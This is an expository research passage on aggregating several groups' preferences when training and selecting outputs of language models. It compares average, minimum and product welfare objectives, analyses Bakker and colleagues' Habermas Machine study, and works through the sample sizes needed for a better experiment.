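Training with explicit welfare objectives became an active research topic in 2024. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, first circulated that March, analyses all three objectives for a model that learns from several known parties, which can be people or groups. Its opening example has two equally large parties and three responses. One party values the responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons, each response wins half the time, so a single reward model gives them equal scores. With a separate reward model for each party, the product and the minimum are both highest for the middle response, while the average is 0.5 for all three.

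Developers therefore need to record who made each comparison, and they may need more than one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split into strongly opposed halves. Two per person can be enough to recover the different types of voter, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

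The 2024 method learns the parties' reward models jointly, so that data from one party can help identify the features that matter to others. It then evaluates each way of responding by its welfare under the least favourable rewards still plausible given the data. This discourages the model from relying on high scores that few comparisons support. The method's guarantees assume linear reward models and honest feedback.

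The method also adds a constant to make all rewards positive, so its choice under the Nash objective can depend on that constant, as it does with raw approval scores.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* describes MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) as learning a mixture of reward models and training a language model on the egalitarian objective, without needing each person's group membership in advance. Among the successors it lists, Xiong and Singh (2025) made optimizing for different objectives more efficient, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined models already trained for different preferences, and Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed parties with users whose preferences depend on context. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) found that participants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, including under the cautious method described above.

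### Choosing whose feedback to collect

A welfare objective can also influence training through the choice of data. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start from the fact that human feedback is expensive. Developers can have a language model guess most people's preferences, but the guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues therefore use a welfare objective to decide whom to ask. In their method, $U_i$ measures how accurately the training labels represent person $i$. The value of asking that person about one more comparison is approximately

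$$\text{expected gain in accuracy}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$$

where $w_i$ is any extra priority the developer assigns to the person and ε (epsilon) is a small positive constant. At α = 1 this is almost the $1/u$ weight from Nash training. Each answer improves the person's accuracy and so reduces their priority for the next question.

The experiments used simulated people from four regions and revealed the true preference for 20% of comparisons. With α = 6 and double priority for a designated tenth of the people, the trained models achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using true labels for every comparison, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method.

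Most of this advantage came from accurately estimating where the guesses were wrong. The choice of α made little difference. With equal priorities, raising α from 0 to 6 improved label accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Ding and colleagues also compared four welfare settings after training in two regions. For people in the training data, none of the accuracy measures varied by more than 0.13 points across the settings in either region, whereas the method beat choosing questions at random by at least 0.37 points.

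The small effect of α is understandable because the simulated people started with similar accuracy. In the African collection, for example, the average was 82% and the worst tenth averaged 77%. With ε set to 0.5, even α = 6 gives someone at 77% only about 25% more weight than someone at 82%. A larger spread in accuracy would make the objective matter more. The experiment measured the accuracy of preference labels, not approval of group statements, so it does not show how α would affect a statement-writing model.

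### Why everyone's approval can favour bland text

As optimization gets stronger, all of these methods risk producing statements that are acceptable because they commit the group to very little. Suppose four people each approve of a draft at 0.70 and a fifth at 0.50. Adding a specific proposal raises the four to 0.75 and lowers the fifth to 0.35. The average rises from 0.66 to 0.67, so the utilitarian objective keeps the proposal. The product falls from 0.120 to 0.111 and the minimum falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so the other two objectives remove it. If every contentious proposal is removed this way, only uncontentious ones remain.

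The average does not protect against bland statements either. A platitude with a predicted approval of 0.90 from everyone scores higher on all three objectives than a substantive position with 0.75 from everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar long-standing criticism of the Borda count, a voting rule that standard reward learning resembles. Under this rule, bland responses that most people find moderately acceptable can have an advantage over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. This is an argument about the voting rule rather than a measurement of how bland language models become, but the project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders also found that groups agreed more easily on bland statements.

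Search can add to the problem. Blair and Larson point out that a method that looks only one token ahead may pick uninformative words because they avoid commitment. Looking further ahead is meant to prevent this but did not always do so. On the question about democracy, the lookahead statement concluded that the state of democracy was "complex and multifaceted". In a separate test with the opinions of 41 people from Bowling Green and Warren County, Kentucky, beam search had the lowest worst-case perplexity of three methods. Its statement called for better housing, public transport, mental health services and roads, and for a welcoming community, but set no priorities among them.

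Training can make a slight preference for bland text much stronger. In the usual method, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which the probability of a response $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and β (beta) is the strength of optimization. If a bland statement scores 0.78 and a specific one scores 0.73, training multiplies the odds of the bland one by 1.6 at β = 10 and by 148 at β = 100. Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety preference collapse. It also undermines later selection, because 16 drafts from such a model may all be versions of the same text.

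One remedy is to change what the scores measure. Fish and colleagues asked participants how well a statement captured their viewpoint, on a scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", rather than whether they agreed with it. A platitude should score badly on that question even among people who don't object to it. In early tests, some of GPT-4o's drafts merely described abortion as a sensitive and controversial topic, so the researchers also added a filter for drafts that took no position. The filter found no such drafts in the final pilot.

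Another remedy is to produce several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues produced five, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. When they matched 100 new participants to the statements in equal numbers, 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A group that needs one shared position cannot do this, but as a check it can add a deliberately empty statement to the pool. If the empty statement wins, the scores are measuring how little a statement gives people to object to.

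## Testing the objectives on real participants

To learn whether the choice of objective matters to the people a statement represents, researchers have to ask a group's members to rate the statements that different objectives select, because predicted approval can't settle the question. Bakker and colleagues did this in a 2022 study, which still appears to be the only direct comparison of the average, the minimum and the product in which people rated statements written for their own group.

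### How the study worked

Bakker and colleagues needed many questions that divide people. They wrote 152 by hand and used them as examples for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which generated 3,500 more. They checked each question and kept 2,922, dropping those that made no sense, required technical knowledge, concerned other countries or were likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. They set aside 302 questions on 14 topics to test the system on unfamiliar subjects.

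The participants lived in the UK and joined through a crowdsourcing site in groups of four or five. Each group answered four questions. For each question, participants had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, then waited up to two minutes while the models generated statements. They rated every statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales, then rated them all again in a new order.

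Bakker and colleagues prompted Chinchilla to write the first drafts, then fine-tuned it on those that participants had rated highly for quality. They repeated the data collection with the improved model and fine-tuned again on 3,880 drafts from both rounds. The appendix puts the cut-off at an average quality rating above 5, while the main text puts it at 6. This training taught the model to write good statements but not to pursue the average, the minimum or the product.

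Bakker and colleagues used welfare objectives to choose the example statements included in some of the prompts. They drew these examples from the ten earlier statements that ranked highest under a chosen objective. They sampled the inequality aversion α from a log-normal distribution, which gives mostly moderate values and a few very large ones, so that the training data would cover the whole family of objectives. The finished system used the objective only at the end, to select one of 16 drafts.

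The approval predictor was a second copy of Chinchilla with an extra layer that returned a single score. It was trained on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart. Leaving out closer pairs improved its accuracy, even on a test that included them.

### What selecting by the average achieved

Bakker and colleagues tested the average most thoroughly. Groups preferred statements selected for their average predicted approval to those from a prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. The selected statements also had higher average and minimum agreement than those from the baselines.

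Most of that advantage came from fine-tuning. Adding the selection step to the fine-tuned model had a smaller effect. In a regression on participants' agreement ratings, its coefficient was 0.12 (p = 0.011), which means the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale were about 13% higher with the selection step. On the unfamiliar topics, the coefficient was 0.26, or about 30% higher odds.

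Selection increased unanimity more. The table covers questions on which at least one group member disagreed with the others before seeing any drafts.

| System | Statement less divisive than the original question | Everyone at least somewhat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 by the average | **65.6%** | **40.8%** |

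Fine-tuning on quality alone did not increase the rate of unanimous support. Choosing among 16 drafts by predicted approval raised that rate by about nine percentage points, even though the selection rule gives no extra weight to the participant least likely to approve.

The statements also depended on whose opinions the model received. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, the included members rated their agreement 0.5 points higher on average than the excluded members did (95% interval 0.2 to 0.7), according to slides from a talk on the study. So the system could favour some people over others, and the choice of objective matters only if it can.

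### No objective won on its own measure

Bakker and colleagues describe their comparison of the objectives in a supplement. The fine-tuned model wrote statements, which were selected by the average, the minimum or the product. Participants rated them, and the researchers calculated the average, minimum and product of each group's real ratings. If the objectives worked as intended, the statement selected by each objective should usually score highest on that objective when it is calculated from the real ratings.

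The expected differences did not appear. Comparing three pairs of objectives on three measures gave nine results, and in eight of them the 95% interval included an even split. In the ninth, contrary to expectation, statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum.

That one exception is weak evidence that the average protects dissenters better. If the objectives made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one interval would exclude an even split. The comparisons reuse the same ratings, so the real chance is probably lower, but still not negligible.

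The eight other results are weak evidence that the objectives are equivalent, because the comparison was small. Bakker and colleagues do not give its sample size, but their other evaluations account for all but about 291 of the 1,687 evaluation participants. That would leave roughly 230 to 290 rounds, each with one group and one question. Bakker and colleagues also ignored ties, which are common when the measure is the lowest of four or five whole-number ratings. A study needs 194 untied rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting that one objective beats another in 60% of them.

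A 60% win rate would be a large effect here. In another of the study's experiments, the 70-billion-parameter system beat a version 50 times smaller in 59.4% of comparisons, and Bakker and colleagues describe the benefit of adding the selection step as similar. Changing the selection method is likely to have a much smaller effect than adding the step did. If the effect were a third as large, the win rate would be about 53%, and detecting it would take around 2,200 untied rounds.

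### Why the average may already help dissenters

Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting statements by average predicted approval also tends to raise low approvals, so the results closely resemble those of the other objectives. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be.

Suppose each person's approval of a draft is the sum of a shared part, which reflects qualities everyone values, and an individual part, which is independent for each person. Both are normally distributed, and the predictor is perfect. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shared part across drafts and δ that of the individual part. In a group of five, the variance across drafts is

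$$\tau^2+0.20\,\delta^2\ \text{ for the average},\qquad \tau^2+0.45\,\delta^2\ \text{ for the minimum}$$

and the covariance between the two equals the variance of the average. When a designer picks the draft with the highest average, the expected minimum therefore rises by as much as the average does. Picking by the minimum raises the minimum further, and the ratio of the two gains is the square root of the ratio of the variances.

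| Individual differences (δ) compared with shared quality (τ) | Share of the possible gain in the minimum that the average achieves |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half as large | 97% |
| Equal | 91% |
| Twice as large | 80% |
| No shared quality at all | 67% |

Under this model, the average thus gets at least two thirds of the benefit, even when the drafts have no common strengths or weaknesses. If shared and individual variation are equal, a test would have to detect the last 9% of the gain. This makes the explanation plausible, and it does not require any flaw in the predictor or the participants.

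But the model assumes independent tastes, which is least realistic on the questions where the choice of objective matters most. If two members want opposite things, a draft that pleases one displeases the other, so the average barely changes while the minimum changes a lot. If their tastes are perfectly opposed and the drafts do not differ in any quality they both value, selecting by the average does nothing to raise the minimum. The explanation also accounts only for a small difference between the objectives. It cannot explain why selecting by the average would produce higher minimum approval than selecting by the minimum, if that result was more than luck.

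### Other possible explanations

Bakker and colleagues did not test their explanation against alternatives, so those below are hypotheses.

The drafts may have been too similar for the average and the minimum to select different ones. In the talk, Bakker and colleagues illustrated the choice of objective with two statements, one with predicted scores of −10, 9 and 10 from three people, and another with scores of 0, 3 and 5. The average selects the first and the minimum selects the second. A real pool may rarely contain two drafts that differ so much. The system shuffled the order of the opinions before writing each draft, which adds some variety, but it also excluded the least likely words at each step, which removes some. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for producing diverse candidates beyond preventing the model from proposing exactly the same statement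 twice.

The supplement does not specify whether all three objectives were applied to the same 16 drafts. If each had its own pool, the statements would have differed by chance, even when the objectives would have ranked the same draft highest in a shared pool. This variation would have made a real difference between the objectives harder to detect.

The groups may have been too like-minded to show much difference between the objectives. The participants were UK crowdworkers, and the researchers had removed the most inflammatory questions. Only 50.6% of the questions that groups discussed in the main evaluation had a dissenter at the start, and only 37.1% did on the unfamiliar topics. If half the questions are divisive, an objective that wins 60% of the time on those and 50% on the rest has an overall win rate of only about 55%.

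The ratings were noisy, so Bakker and colleagues excluded 31% of the evaluation participants as unreliable, which may have affected the minimum. If they calculated each group's minimum from the remaining members, they often left out someone whose predicted approval had influenced the choice of statement. If unreliable participants were spread randomly across groups, only 16% of groups of five and 23% of groups of four would have kept all their members, and about three groups in ten would have lost the member with the lowest predicted approval.

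Errors in the predictor affect the minimum more than the average, as in the earlier example where selecting by the average found drafts with a higher true minimum. This could explain both the unexpected result and the lack of other differences.

Arbitrary offsets in the scores could have the same effect, because they can change which statement has the highest minimum score but not which has the highest average. The product, or Nash, objective also needs positive scores, and Bakker and colleagues do not explain how they handled negative ones, so the comparison may not have tested this objective properly.

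| Possible cause | Could hide a difference | Could make the average do better on the minimum | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average already helps dissenters | Yes | No | Apply each objective to real ratings |
| Similar drafts | Yes | No | Count how often the objectives choose different drafts |
| Like-minded groups | Yes | No | Analyse divisive questions separately |
| Noisy ratings | Yes | Only by luck | Compare each person's first and second ratings |
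| Prediction errors | Yes | Yes | Compare predicted approval with real ratings |
| Arbitrary offsets | Yes | Yes | See whether the person with the lowest predicted approval gives the lowest rating |

The last check, how often the predictor correctly identifies the lowest rater, is easy to do with the records of any such study. In a group of five, random guessing would identify that person 20% of the time. If the predictor does little better, the study has hardly tested the egalitarian objective.

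### Comparisons since 2022

DeepMind's later work moved to predicted rankings, and its experiments compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. Tessler and colleagues found that the system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements it wrote after participants' criticism gave minority views more than proportional weight. Inviting objections to a draft may therefore help a minority as much as changing the objective would.

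Other researchers have compared methods without asking participants to rate the results. Blair and Larson used perplexity and a language model as judge. *Habermolt* (2026), which studies AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, compares ten ways of writing and choosing statements, using GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to score them. One method asks a model for 15 deliberately diverse candidates, and another family of methods ties each agent's statement to that agent's opinion. The paper also discusses "statement-pool collapse", so variety among the candidates is still a practical concern.

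Model judges are cheap enough to evaluate thousands of rounds, but they may be unreliable for this question. When Moore and colleagues gave their health-policy cases to GPT-4, it favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. Yet in the main cases where the two rules agreed, it chose their shared answer significantly more often than chance in only one of four conditions, the one in which the prompt described how to calculate the product. People with charts chose it most of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the three newer models that Du tested in 2026 favoured the larger total to very different degrees. A judge asked which statement is best for a group could therefore favour whichever objective matches its existing bias.

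The closest human evidence is still the experiment by Moore and colleagues, which concerned material benefits. Its design is more useful here than its result, because it focused on cases where the rules disagreed and used cases where they agreed to check that participants understood the task.

### Designing a better test

A similar design would work for group statements. It has to separate how often the objectives choose different statements from how much people care when they do. The 2022 comparison combined the two.

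Before applying any objective, the designer puts the predictor's scores on a common positive scale, for example by calibrating them to absolute ratings. Halpern and colleagues review several theoretical results suggesting that feedback only slightly richer than pairwise comparisons could make many more welfare objectives usable. The designer then applies every objective to the same pool of statements, which should include drafts written on behalf of different members.

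For each group and question, the system should save all the predicted approvals and the draft that each objective selects. A round is contested if two objectives select different drafts. The designer should also read a sample of contested pairs, because two drafts may differ only in wording. None of this requires new participants, because the Habermas Machine's questions and data are public. A designer can generate drafts for those opinions and estimate how many rounds are contested before recruiting anyone. If 1% are contested, the choice of objective hardly matters for that system, and an experiment on people is probably not worth running.

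Participants need to rate drafts only in rounds where the objectives select different ones. The system can check for this while participants wait for the drafts, and move the group on to another question if the objectives agree. Otherwise, every member rates both drafts, in random order and without knowing which objective selected which. A few rounds should include a pair that differs obviously, for example because one draft plainly rejects a member's view. If the ratings don't show even that difference, the test is not sensitive enough.

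It is better to screen participants before forming groups. A short practice task with repeated statements can identify inconsistent raters early. Removing them afterwards, as was done in 2022, breaks up most of the groups and makes the minimum hard to interpret.

**The designer should choose the main outcome in advance.** In a test of the average against the minimum, this could be the difference in the lowest real rating, with the difference in the average rating reported as the tradeoff. The designer should also publish the full distribution, because summary figures can hide what changed. For example, ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 average 5.2, and ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 average 4.8. In the second set, the minimum is two points higher and the average is 0.4 lower, but four people who agreed in the first set now only somewhat agree. Since the statement will carry everyone's name, it would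 be worth asking each person directly whether they would accept its publication.

The designer can test the objectives without the predictor by having everyone in some groups rate a larger set of drafts twice. Each objective chooses a draft using the first set of ratings, and the designer evaluates that draft with the second set, so that a lucky rating that helps a draft win doesn't also raise its score. This shows how much the objectives differ when they use people's real views. If they still produce almost the same results, the cause is the drafts, the group, or the average's tendency to help dissenters. If they differ with real ratings but not with predicted ones, the predictor is the cause.

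### How many participants the test needs

Suppose the designer wants to know whether the draft chosen by the minimum has a higher lowest rating than the draft chosen by the average. Each contested round gives one difference between the two lowest ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of contested rounds must be about

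$$n=\frac{7.85\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between rounds. The constant is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

If the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.4 points on the seven-point scale and $s$ is 1.5, then $n$ is 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.16, or 111 contested rounds. If the objectives disagree in 20% of rounds, the system has to collect opinions for 555 rounds to find 111 contested ones. With four questions per group, that takes 139 groups of five, or 695 people. The table shows how the numbers change with the size of the difference.

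| Difference in the lowest rating | Contested rounds | Rounds with written opinions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 50 | 250 | 315 |
| 0.4 points | 111 | 555 | 695 |
| 0.2 points | 442 | 2,210 | 2,765 |

The value of $s$ is a guess that should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study. The formula also assumes that rounds are independent, but rounds from the same group are not quite independent. If each group contributed four contested rounds whose differences had a correlation of 0.1, the designer would need 30% more contested rounds.

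Using a shared pool greatly reduces the number of rounds participants must rate. If each objective drew its own 16 drafts and participants rated the results of every round, a difference of 0.4 in a fifth of the rounds would average 0.08 across all rounds. With the same $s$, detecting that difference would take about 2,760 rated rounds, 25 times as many as the contested design needs and roughly ten times as many as the 2022 comparison probably had.

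A null result would also be more informative. If 111 contested rounds showed no average difference in the lowest ratings, the 95% interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.28 points, which rules out the 0.4-point difference that the designer cared about. The objectives disagree in only 20% of rounds, so the interval for the average effect across all rounds would be about −0.06 to 0.06. The first interval is still the relevant one for a single contested statement, and the group affected would want to know its own ratings rather than the average.
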